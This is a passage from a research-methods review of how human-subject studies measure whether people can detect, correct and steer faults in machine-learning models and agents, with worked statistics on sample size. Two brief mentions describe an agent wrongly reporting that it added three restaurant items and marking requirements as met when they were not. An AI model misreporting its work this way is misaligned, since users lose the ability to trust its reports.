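| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the concept display was the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and that it did so only when they had been warned. But among people who saw the concept display, the warning lowered the median rating by one point for both the faulty model and the sound one, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. Among people who saw only predictions, it lowered the median rating of the sound model and left the faulty one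 at 4. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so these results only hint at how well people could tell the models apart.

Some faults are also easier to see than others. In tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues compared two visible signals, a tag and a pattern of stripes, with a blurred background. Highlighting and concept displays could reveal reliance on the tag and stripes when someone knew what to test for, but did poorly with the blur. A study that plants only obvious tags will therefore overstate how well people find faults in general. Highlights also often fell on the tag even when the model did not use it, so a careful user could wrongly conclude that it did.

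*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the conclusion about unknown signals. It proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues that some may be effective at exposing spurious signals that nobody has named in advance. But people may not notice the necessary information even when an explanation contains it, and testing whether they do requires participants. Both papers study explanation methods for image classifiers and similar networks of their time, so neither settles how well people can use a language model's written reasoning to find its faults.

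### A clearer model with less visible mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it goes wrong. They ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment sale prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two or eight facts about an apartment, and both versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

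The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw either formula kept their own price estimates closer to the inflated price than people who saw no formula did. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, which used prices closer to the American average.

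In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they met the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a detectable difference. The fourth experiment returned to the earlier order, but some participants also saw a message pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated price. With the message, participants' prices were further from it on average, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

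Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. They also considered anchoring. Participants in the first two experiments had just predicted the model's output, and those who predicted it accurately would have had a high number in mind. The fourth experiment left out the prediction step and the difference remained, so anchoring on one's own prediction cannot fully explain it.

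These experiments measured how far people moved from the model's price, not whether they flagged an error. A person could notice the unusual number of bathrooms and still adjust the price too little. On ordinary apartments, people's estimates were on average less accurate than the model's, so a design that only encourages disagreement would make those estimates worse. The message appeared only beside the unusual apartments, so the experiments don't show how often a real warning system would lead people to replace good predictions with worse ones. The model was also a short formula for apartment prices, and a different kind of explanation might distract people less.

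### Helping people choose what to check

People can't read every message in a large inbox, so whether they find the errors depends on which messages they check. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) gave 48 people, none of them computer science majors, ten minutes to find errors among 200 newsgroup messages, about 30 of which the classifier had put in the wrong category. Each person used four versions of the tool, in varying order and with different messages.

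| Messages the tool marked as worth checking first | Average number of errors found |
|---|---|
| Those the classifier was least sure about | 12.2 |
| Those least like its training messages | 10.3 |
| Those with few informative words | 10.0 |
| None | 6.5 |

The hit rate was about 41% with the best guidance and 22% without any. Unlike the unguided version, the guided versions also copied a person's judgement to similar messages, so the improvement may not come entirely from the order of checking.

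False alarms are harder to calculate. When people using the guided versions firmly marked a category as wrong, they were right 77% of the time, judged by the original newsgroup labels. For "maybe wrong" marks, this fell to 43%, possibly because some people used them as reminders to come back later. These figures are the shares of marks that were right, but a false-alarm rate also requires the number of correctly categorised messages people examined. An unmarked message might be one that someone judged to be fine or one they never opened. If the software records which messages people open, researchers can distinguish errors people saw but didn't recognise from errors they never reached.

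Sending people to the least certain predictions can miss errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. For example, a classifier confidently filed a message asking about the Mission Aviation Fellowship under computers instead of religion. Only 9 of 24 people found the error when the tool prioritised uncertain predictions, compared with 19 of 23 when it prioritised messages with few informative words. In offline tests with several classifiers, Groce and colleagues found that prioritising uncertain predictions stopped helping with high-confidence errors, while prioritising messages unlike the training data usually still helped. A planted-fault study should therefore include some confident errors, or it will favour tools that can't find them.

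### Judging a model one has trained

In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) observed seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist building gesture-controlled music systems with Wekinator. Participants could test a model by trying gestures and listening to or watching the results. They could also use cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the model on part of the examples and tests it on the rest.

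The composers never used cross-validation. The students used it once per task on average and tried the model directly 4.8 times. The cellist used cross-validation 1.8 times on average and tried the model directly 5.4 times, but the researchers required her to try each new version so that she could rate it from 1 to 10.

Fiebrink and colleagues compared the musician's ratings with cross-validation accuracy for six tasks in which she trained at least three versions of the model. In four of them the correlation was negative, between −0.44 and −0.74, so she tended to prefer the versions with lower accuracy. In one of the four, this was because she had mislabelled every example of one bow position in an early training set. The model learned these labels easily and scored well on the examples held out for testing, which had the same mistake, but it was useless when she played. In the other three,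 she had probably varied something else along with the gesture, such as the string she was playing, and the model had learned that instead.

The correlations come from one musician and in some cases very few versions, so their exact size means little. The mislabelled examples still clearly show that data a user has supplied can't reveal mistakes repeated throughout it. To find such mistakes, the researcher needs independently labelled examples, or new ones that the user produces under realistic conditions.

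People who tried the model could also judge qualities that accuracy doesn't measure. The cellist was less bothered by confusions that a human cellist might make, and she wanted the output to change cleanly from one bow position to the next. Some composers valued surprising sounds. A researcher's list of faults would miss these criteria unless participants said beforehand which mistakes would make the model unusable.

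### Checking an agent's work

Checking an agent's answer about museum prices may require visiting several websites, and a well-written answer gives few signs of where it went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran two further studies, each with twelve participants who decided whether an agent's finished answer was right.

The first compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. They recognized right answers as right 92%, 83% and 100% of the time, respectively. Each summary came with its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly, so harder questions may explain why participants caught fewer wrong answers with the flowchart. More generally, participants' comments suggest that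 several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, even though a sensible sequence of steps can easily contain a wrong number.

In the final study, each person judged four answers with the ordinary record of the agent's actions and four with a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Based on the published averages for each kind of response, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from false alarms, which fell from 2 to 0.

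Pooling everyone's answers and applying the half-case correction gives a d′ of about 1.4 for the ordinary record and 2.2 for the new display. This apparently large improvement depends entirely on those two false alarms. With so few cases, a study should report the counts beside any d′.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the standardised difference of 0.01 to 1.88. Green check marks may have contributed, because the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it was not. Participants also identified errors about 40 seconds faster on average with the new display, but the interval for that difference included zero.

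People could use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves. Repeating the task is a legitimate check, but it defeats the purpose of an agent meant to save work. Researchers should record how long people take to check an answer and how long others take to do the task from scratch. They should also note whether the agent's record contains evidence of the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. A checker could in principle find such an error by reading the record, but a missing source may leave no trace there.

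### Where the right answers come from

For their last two studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took questions with known answers from AssistantBench, a collection of web tasks, and updated the answers that had changed. When a task changes something, a researcher can check the result directly. In the first study, one participant believed the agent's report that it had added three items to a restaurant order, but the browser showed only two.

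When there is no answer key, experts have to examine the runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes this as difficult and expensive, because the runs are long, full of images and often ambiguous. At least two people should label each run without seeing each other's verdicts, and the study should report how often they agreed before discussing them. If competent experts can't agree on a case, the study should not score anyone else's answer on it as a hit or a false alarm.

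Researchers can avoid part of this work by planting a fault in an answer they have already checked. They verify one run thoroughly, then make a copy in which the agent misreads a price and carries the mistake through to its conclusion. Half the participants judge the original and half judge the copy. The two versions have the same question, length and writing style, so a difference in how often people flag them must come from the fault or from chance. The researchers still need to check that the altered run is realistic, since an edit that contradicts the next sentence would be much easier to spot than an agent's own mistake.

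Some questions have several defensible answers. For example, the Seattle Aquarium charged different prices on different days and offered a discount to Washington residents. Participants who noticed the daily prices disagreed about whether to use the average, the maximum or the weekend price. The researcher can specify the date and place of residence in the question, but this makes the task less like an ordinary request, even though it makes scoring easier. Alternatively, the researcher can ask participants to state their assumptions before they see the agent's answer, then score their judgement against the price that follows from those assumptions.

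## Measuring whether users can correct or steer the model

A user who notices that the mail sorter misfiles messages containing "season" can try to correct the error by relabelling messages or changing the word's weight. Afterwards the sorter might handle the word correctly everywhere, or only in the messages the user opened, or it might start making mistakes with other words. A single accuracy score can't distinguish these results, so a study of correction or steering needs several scores.

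### The test procedure

1. The researcher states the goal in a form that someone can score, such as "baseball messages that contain 'season' go to the baseball folder".
2. Before the participant changes anything, the researcher saves the starting model and measures it on every set of cases that the final test will use.
3. The participant works towards the goal within a fixed budget of time or attempts, and the software saves the model after each change.
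4. The researcher measures the final model on the cases the participant worked on, on held-out cases of the same kind, and on cases where its behaviour should not have changed.

In an invented example, Dan and Eva start with a sorter that has a planted fault, which makes it send most messages containing "season" to the hockey folder. Both work on the same ten misfiled baseball messages. Dan raises the baseball weight of ordinary words in those messages, such as "team" and "Saturday", until all ten move to the baseball folder. Eva raises the baseball weight of "season". The table shows how many messages the sorter sorts correctly.

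| Messages | At the start | After Dan's changes | After Eva's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 misfiled messages they worked on | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 unseen baseball messages with "season" | 10 | 14 | 41 |
| 50 unseen hockey messages with "season" | 49 | 48 | 43 |
| 300 unseen messages without "season" | 270 | 252 | 269 |

Dan has a perfect score on the messages he worked on, but his sorter now gets 314 of the 400 unseen messages right, down from 329 at the start. Eva's sorter gets 353 right, but she has also pushed six hockey messages into the wrong folder. The researcher found these errors only by testing hockey messages that contain "season".

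Whether a study limits time or the number of changes affects the result. If each change takes fifteen seconds to appear, the delay counts against the tool under a time limit, such as the ten minutes that Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed, but not under a limit on changes. A researcher who saves every version can report the result after a given number of minutes and after a given number of changes.

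If a language model's answers vary between runs, the researcher should run the unrelated cases twice on the starting model to measure that variation. Only changes beyond it are likely to be side effects of what the participant did.

### Producibility and steerability

People can end up with a poor result because the model can't produce a better one, or because they can't get the model to produce the better one it is capable of. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two causes with a short piece of arithmetic:

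best possible result − user's result = (best possible result − model's best) + (model's best − user's result).

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose an ideal picture for someone's presentation would score 10, the best picture the model can make would score 8, and the user gets one that scores 5. The producibility gap is 2 points and the steerability gap is 3, for a total shortfall of 5. If a more capable model could make a picture that scores 9 but the user still got a 5, the gaps would be 1 and 4, and the user would be no better off. With the original model, a better interface that took the user from 5 to 7 would cut the steerability gap from 3 points to 1.

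In practice, researchers rarely know the best result a model could produce, or exactly what the user wants. Vafa and colleagues solve both problems by having the model produce an output, showing it to the participant as the goal, and asking them to get the same model to reproduce it. They define the score of any output x as

r(x) = −d(g, x),

where g is the goal and d is how different people judge the two to be. Distances are never negative, and the distance from g to itself is 0, so the best possible score is 0. The model has already produced g, so the model's best score is also 0. The producibility gap is therefore 0 − 0 = 0. If the user's output is at distance d from the goal, its score is −d, and the steerability gap is 0 − (−d) = d. The whole distance between the goal and the user's output is then a failure of steering.

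Most of the image models in the study start from random numbers, set by a "seed", so the same prompt can give different pictures. Participants did not know the goal picture's seed, so they might have been unable to reproduce the picture exactly with any prompt. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the main experiment and let participants choose seeds as well as prompts, participants did not steer significantly better or worse.

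A model can have a small steerability gap and still not be useful. For example, a model that could produce only one picture would be perfectly steerable, because everyone would reach the goal immediately. When Vafa and colleagues restricted one image model to fewer seeds, people came closer to their goals, but the model became worse at matching pictures from other models.

The same method can work for the mail sorter. A researcher first trains a target sorter using only the controls and time that participants will have, then asks participants to train a sorter that makes the same decisions on a set of example messages. The share of unseen messages that the two sorters file differently measures the steerability gap. If the goal is accuracy instead, the researcher has to search for the best sorter the controls can produce, and may not find it. If the search finds one that is 92% accurate and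 a participant reaches 85%, the steerability gap is at least 7 percentage points and the producibility gap is at most 8.

### Reproducing pictures and headlines

In the March 2025 version of their study, Vafa and colleagues tested ten models that generate pictures from text. They recruited 277 people online, who made five attempts at each of 554 goal pictures, producing 2,770 pictures in total. Other people then compared these pictures with the goals.

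Raters said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the pictures if they had wanted the goal picture. They said they would be very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%. In 62% of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first, compared with the 50% expected if revising the prompt made no difference. This figure ranged from 51% to 74% across individual models.

Poor descriptions are only part of the reason, because people often described the right picture and got a different one. Raters also judged whether each prompt better described the goal or the picture it had actually produced. They chose the goal 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% by the fifth attempt. If the models followed prompts closely, these figures should be well below 50%, because each prompt had produced the other picture.

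Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller study with five language models, 62 participants and 118 headlines. Participants saw a plain headline and a restyled goal headline, and had five attempts to get the model to rewrite the first into the second. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and final attempts were not reliably closer to the goal than first ones. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the goal headline, because otherwise they could have told the model to repeat it. This rule makes the task harder than ordinary editing, where people can type the word they want.

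In both studies, the researchers chose the goals, and participants could look at them throughout. In real use, people often have only a vague idea of what they want, which may make steering harder or may make them easier to please. To reflect ordinary use, a study also needs to have participants judge their own progress. *ArtWhisperer* (2023), an earlier prompting game with target pictures, showed players each of their previous prompts with its score. That feedback makes the game more engaging, but people using an image model at work don't have it.

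### Blind edits: separating steering from luck

Someone who makes five attempts will usually have one that is better than the first, even if they learn nothing. In the picture study, the best attempt scored 23% higher than the first on an automatic measure of similarity. To find out how much of this gain could come from more attempts alone, Vafa and colleagues had a language model write variations of each person's first prompt. They did not give the model the goal or the picture that the first prompt had produced. The best picture from these variations achieved 52% of the human improvement when the model made as many rewrites as the person, and 87% when it made 20.

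This suggests that much of what looks like learning comes from trying several prompts and keeping the best result. But the blind rewrites were not purely random, because a language model may add detail to almost any prompt, which could bring the picture closer to a detailed goal. Rerunning the original prompt with new seeds as a second baseline would show how much improvement comes from chance alone.

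Blind rewriting can also make results worse. The Decoder describes an experiment with 1,891 people in which UC Berkeley researchers found that automatic rewriting removed nearly 58% of the image model DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. Vafa and colleagues' calculation keeps only the best of several pictures, so a bad rewrite does not lower the result, but a user who submits only one prompt has no other picture to choose if the rewrite is bad.

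Researchers can use the same kind of baseline for a classifier. Suppose a mail sorter starts at 70% accuracy on unseen messages, and each participant makes ten changes to its word weights. For the baseline, a program also makes ten changes, but without using any messages or predictions. It randomly chooses the words, the folders and whether to raise or lower each weight, and it copies the sizes of its changes from the participants' changes. The researcher runs the program 1,000 times and averages the results.

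| | Starting accuracy | After the tenth change | Best version along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Blind program | 70% | 69% | 76% |

Participants' best versions gained 12 percentage points and the program's best gained 6, so blind changes achieved half the human improvement. After the tenth change, participants were up 10 points and the program was down 1. Comparing the best versions overstates both gains, because the researcher picks them using the right answers, which a user normally doesn't have. It is better to let participants return to any earlier version and submit the one they think is best, so that the study measures whether they can recognise an improvement as well as make one.

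### Eight practitioners and two faults

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied a control that acts directly on a model's internal activity. Their tool, SemanticLens, splits the activity of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, into thousands of components. Each component responds to something in a picture, such as written text or a woman. The tool ranks components by how much they contributed to a prediction, and the user can adjust them with sliders. The new activation is

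old activation × (1 + m),

where m runs from −1 to 1. If a component's activation is 4, setting m to −1 turns it off, setting it to −0.5 reduces it to 2, and setting it to 1 doubles it to 8. A component with an activation of 0 stays at 0 whatever the user does.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers thought aloud for about 40 minutes while working on two known faults. In the first, text written on a picture could override what the picture showed. In the second, changing a man to a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. For each fault, participants first looked at the ranked components without being able to change them, then received the sliders.

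| | Text overrides the picture | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible component | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

(The summary row of the published table gives 1.3 for the last figure. The eight participants' attempts add up to 12, which makes the average 1.5, as in the paper's text.)

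One participant corrected the text fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or finding the component that caused it. Only one of the eight participants understood that the slider multiplies a component's activation. Four thought it changed the model's weights, and one thought it retrained the model. People could therefore use the control without knowing how it worked, at least on these examples.

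The tool displayed the correct label beside each picture, so participants could move sliders until the prediction matched it. One participant turned up components related to bananas until the model predicted "Banana". This corrected the prediction, but the model may still be just as easy to fool with text. A blind baseline would help here too, because if a program that adjusts highly ranked components at random also reaches the right label in three or four attempts, the eight corrections are weak evidence that participants were steering skilfully.

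Labarta and colleagues point out that a 100% success rate is a ceiling effect. If another tool had also scored eight out of eight, the study could not have shown which was better. With so few participants, the true success rate could also be well below 100%. Both faults had visible clues, so participants could often guess the cause from the picture alone. Researchers could use a pilot study to find faults that about half of people manage to correct, then use those in the main study.

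The fall from 2.1 attempts to 1.5 is also hard to interpret, because everyone did the gender task second. They may have improved with practice, or the gender task may have been easier. The fixed order also affects the finding that six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded once they had the sliders. By then they had spent more time with the tool, and an interviewer had asked them about trust.

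A more serious limitation is that the study measured only whether participants corrected the picture in front of them. A participant who turns off the "woman" component so that the model recognises a female doctor as a doctor might also make it call a female nurse a doctor. Researchers could check for this by applying each participant's final setting to unseen pictures of male and female doctors and nurses, and to pictures unrelated to jobs.

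Three participants warned that changing one component could affect others, and three pointed out that correcting individual predictions doesn't guarantee a general improvement. One suggested displaying a global score so that users could decide whether a local fix was worth its wider effects.

### Teaching on one track and testing on others

Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, had people teach a model and then tested it on cases they had not used for teaching. In the study, 34 people taught an agent to drive in a racing game, and 29 of them had little or no experience of developing AI. All gave demonstrations with a game controller. Half could also give written instructions, such as "slow down before turns", which a language model turned into the structure of the driving program. The others trained an ordinary neural network from demonstrations alone.

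Each participant taught and tested an agent on one track and decided when to stop. Zhu and colleagues then ran each finished agent on ten new tracks, with 47 starting positions on each. They also tested the agents on the original track from unusual starting positions and with random disturbances to their controls.

| Test | Advantage in average speed with instructions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
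| New tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Original track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Original track, disturbed controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

On the original track under normal conditions, the averages were 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the groups were equivalent there, so a researcher who tested only that track would have missed the benefit of instructions. This is a good argument for held-out tests, but the contrast between the original and new tracks is less clear than it seems. They counted any difference below 9 as equivalent, a threshold larger than the 8.1 advantage on new tracks. The 95% interval for the difference on the original track, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −6 to 10, so the advantage there could have been as large as on the new tracks.

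Participants also estimated how well their agent would do. The group that gave instructions rated its agents more highly on the familiar track, but the two groups' expectations for new tracks did not differ significantly (averages of 4.5 and 3.9). With 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, people could not clearly tell from watching an agent on one track how it would drive on another. The two groups' usability ratings were almost identical, so they did not reflect the difference in driving either.

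People who gave instructions used about 44% less demonstration data. They also took 36 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the others. This difference was not significant, but because there was no fixed time limit, extra time could explain some of the advantage. The researchers could have let people decide when to stop, which is realistic, and also tested the model each person had after, say, 20 minutes.

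Within the instruction group, agents became about 1.2 units faster with each new version. Zhu and colleagues think the agents improved because people gave better-targeted demonstrations and instructions after seeing what the agent did. But each new version also had more material to learn from. Training an agent on the same amount of driving, all recorded before people saw any results, would show whether the targeting helped.

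The researchers excluded one participant whose agent's average speed was 7.3, compared with an overall mean of 49.3. An agent that only steered left would have reached 7.7. A study of whether people can teach an agent should report the comparison with and without that person, because a very bad agent is also a result.

### Choosing a change instead of describing it

Prompts require people to put the change they want into words. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested a writing tool that suggests changes instead. The tool has a language model write 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways the model's internal activity differs between them, and turns up to three of these differences into labelled sliders. For an urgent message about a system crash, the sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness".

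Sixteen people revised the same five texts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts, in varying order and using the same model. Every participant rated the sliders as less mentally demanding, with a median of 2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for prompts. Tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with prompts. All 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

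These results are good evidence that the sliders felt easier and took less time, but not that people steered the text more successfully. Participants rated their own success, with a median of 6 out of 7 for both versions, and nobody else judged the texts. Sixteen people are also too few to show that the two versions were equally good. People stopped when they were satisfied, so they may have finished sooner with the sliders because the text was closer to what they wanted, or because the sliders gave them fewer ideas for further changes.

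Before the sliders appeared, Mallavarapu and Gu recorded what each person intended to change. Independent raters could use these statements to judge whether the final text met the original goal, without knowing which version had produced it. They could also record when someone adopted a new goal after seeing the sliders. A person who switched from "more serious" to "more formal" might have found a better word for the same wish, or might have settled for what the tool offered.

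Studies need a separate test for side effects. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, participants gave a median rating of 4.5, not significantly above the midpoint. After someone raises "Urgency", raters could check whether the crash message still includes the request to join the call and still describes the same problem.

Vafa and colleagues tried a similar approach with pictures and did measure the distance to a goal. After an initial prompt, people repeatedly chose between their current picture and two variations. The study had 500 participants and used a separate, older image model. The researchers trained the system on simulated users to suggest useful variations. In 74% of cases, the final picture was closer to the goal than the first picture was, compared with 55% when people rewrote prompts. The average improvement on the automatic similarity measure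 was 0.053 for choosing pictures and 0.025 for rewriting prompts. For pictures of tile patterns, which are hard to describe, the improvements were 0.072 and 0.029. The abstract of the NeurIPS version also reports a more than twofold improvement from choosing pictures.

The simulated users chose pictures with the same similarity measure that scored the real participants' results, so the system may have learned to make changes that score higher on that measure than they would with human raters. Human raters scored the main experiment and could have checked these results too.

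### How a correction can make the model worse

A small gain in accuracy can hide many new mistakes. Suppose increasing the weight of the word "season" as a sign of hockey fixes 30 of 400 unseen messages and breaks 28 others. Accuracy rises by half a percentage point, but if the 28 newly misfiled messages all come from a baseball club's secretary, the user may be much worse off. A study should therefore count both the cases a correction fixed and the cases it broke, and check whether the broken ones have something in common.

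A tool can help by marking every prediction that has just changed, as EluciDebug does, though the user then has 58 messages to check. The researcher can use the saved versions to see whether a participant's sorter was better halfway through than at the end, and whether the participant noticed.

People can also give a model the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, the sorter linked "season" to baseball because the word occurred three times in the labelled baseball messages. Suppose the user notices those same occurrences and raises the word's smoothing number for baseball from 1 to 4. The word's baseball probability rises from 4% to (3 + 4)/103, or 6.8%, and the sorter's confidence in a message with no other known word rises from 67% to 77%, even though there is no new evidence. If the three occurrences were a coincidence, the user's change makes the sorter's mistake worse.

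The same change would be reasonable if the user knew from years of reading about baseball that its writers use the word more often. A researcher could separate the two cases by having half the participants set word weights before reading the labelled messages and half afterwards. If the second group's sorters become more confident but no more accurate on unseen messages, those participants were probably repeating what their sorters had already learned.

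Using test data to choose between versions of a model can also inflate the chosen version's score. Suppose a screen shows the sorter's accuracy on 100 test messages, and a user tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 20 were really 80% accurate and made their mistakes independently, the best would score about 87% by luck, even though the sorter never trained on those messages. Versions of the same sorter share many mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the best score would still be too high on average. The researcher can let participants check their progress on one set of messages, as they might in real use, and score the version they submit on another set that they have never seen.

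## How many participants a study needs

How many participants a study needs depends on its purpose. A handful may be enough to find a confusing button, but detecting a modest difference between two tools can take a hundred people in each group, because a tool can look good by luck when only eight people try it.

### What researchers do in practice

Studies of systems that let people interact with a model are usually small. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 evaluations from 2012 to 2020. The median number of participants was 6, and a few larger studies, the biggest with 199 people, raised the average to 16. Only 33 of the evaluations reported how long they lasted, and their median was 56 minutes. Only two followed people over the long term.

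Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, found much larger samples, ranging from 3 to 680 participants and averaging 95 across 121 studies. But the two surveys cover different kinds of work. Many of the systems in the first survey were for experts such as doctors and machine-learning engineers, and 65% of the evaluations collected only qualitative data, such as interviews and observations. In the second, only 17% of the studies were purely qualitative, about half of the explanation designs were static, and 22 of the 46 purely quantitative experiments recruited people through online work platforms. It is much easier to recruit 300 people online to look at a screenshot than to recruit 300 radiologists to steer a model for an hour, so the larger samples aren't evidence that researchers have become more careful.

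Many explanation methods may never be tested with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user interview", which left 253 papers, and 128 of these included a human study. That is 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher, because they did not read the other 18,001 papers and their search could easily miss a study whose abstract mentions only "40 nurses". They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested a method with users. They point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

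Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part in their human studies, and some relied on only two or three experts.

In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined the 465 papers published in 2014 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, of which 423 included a user study. The most common sample size was 12, and sizes ranged from 1 to 916,000. Caine warns against choosing 12 just because others have. She also argues that no particular number makes a study valid, since each extra participant adds information, though less than the one before.

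Thirty participants is a common answer. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that only five of 39 papers on systems built around language models had more than 30. MeasuringU's *Do Statistics Really Require 30 Participants?* explains one source of the idea. With about 30 people, averages follow a bell curve closely enough for the standard formulas to work, even if the individual scores do not. For many usability measures, the formulas work with fewer people, but the results can still be very uncertain.

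### Finding interface problems

Suppose each user has a probability p of running into a particular problem, such as failing to notice that the word bars move. One user misses it with probability 1 − p, and n users working separately all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993) found that p averaged about 0.31 in the projects they examined. With five users, the formula then gives 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, which is the basis for the popular advice to test with five users. The table shows how much this percentage depends on p.

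| Share of users who run into the problem | Chance of finding it with 5 users | With 10 users | With 20 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Using an average p makes the rule too optimistic. Suppose a tool has two problems, one that affects 60% of users and one that affects 2%. The average is 31%, so the rule predicts that five users will find 84% of the problems. But they have a 99% chance of finding the first and a 10% chance of finding the second, so on average they find 54%. The rare problem may also be the serious one, such as a shortcut that deletes every label.

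Researchers who estimate p from their own small test usually overestimate it. In a test with five users, any problem someone runs into has affected at least 20% of them, and the problems nobody ran into don't enter the calculation.

Results also vary from one group of five to another. Faulkner (2003) tested 60 people and repeatedly drew random groups from them. Groups of five found about 85% of the known problems on average, but one group found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%.

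In interactive machine learning, some problems appear only when the model is in a certain state. For example, if the sorter's explanations become confusing once one folder is five times larger than the other, five people who label both folders evenly will not see the problem.

Defenders of the rule usually say that Nielsen meant it for repeated rounds of design. With fifteen users available, he recommended three rounds of five, with improvements between rounds. If a problem affects 10% of users and stays in the design, three rounds of five have the same 79% chance of finding it as one round of fifteen. But with three rounds, the team can fix the obvious faults after the first and use the later ones to check whether the fixes worked or caused new problems. This is a good reason to run small tests during development, but it does not justify publishing a single test with five people as evidence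 that a finished tool has few problems.

Experts disagree on how many participants are needed even for this purpose. Caine found recommendations ranging from 4 ± 1 for think-aloud studies to 10 ± 2 for usability tests.

### Estimating a success rate

A team that wants to know what share of users can correct a model needs an estimate and a range around it, usually a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

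Suppose all eight participants succeed, as the eight practitioners did when they corrected an image model's predictions. If the true success rate is q, the chance of eight successes in a row is q^8. The lower end of the interval is the value of q at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

q^8 = 0.025, so q = 0.025^(1/8) = 0.63.

If all eight participants in a study complete a task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 63% to 100%. Even if one in five users would fail the task, the chance that all eight participants succeed is 0.8^8, or about 17%.

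When some people fail, the interval extends in both directions. The table shows exact 95% intervals when 80% of participants succeed.

| Participants | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many people. Strong claims about safety need especially large samples. To show with a 95% interval that at least 95% of users can stop a faulty agent, a researcher would need 72 successes from 72 people. If even one person failed, the researcher would have to test more people.

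These intervals assume that the participants are a random sample of the users in question. If all eight are colleagues of the developer, the interval does not account for how they may differ from other users.

### Comparing two tools

People differ in how well they do with any tool, and these differences can hide the effect of the tool itself. Researchers therefore often describe an effect relative to the spread of people's scores. The most common measure is Cohen's d:

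d = (average with tool A − average with tool B) / standard deviation of people's scores.

Suppose people who can adjust word weights train sorters with an average F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for people who can only label. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.10, then d is 0.4. This difference is modest, since a randomly chosen person who can adjust word weights would beat a randomly chosen label-only person about 61% of the time.

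Researchers usually aim for 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the tools were equally good. For two separate groups, the approximate number of people in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d².

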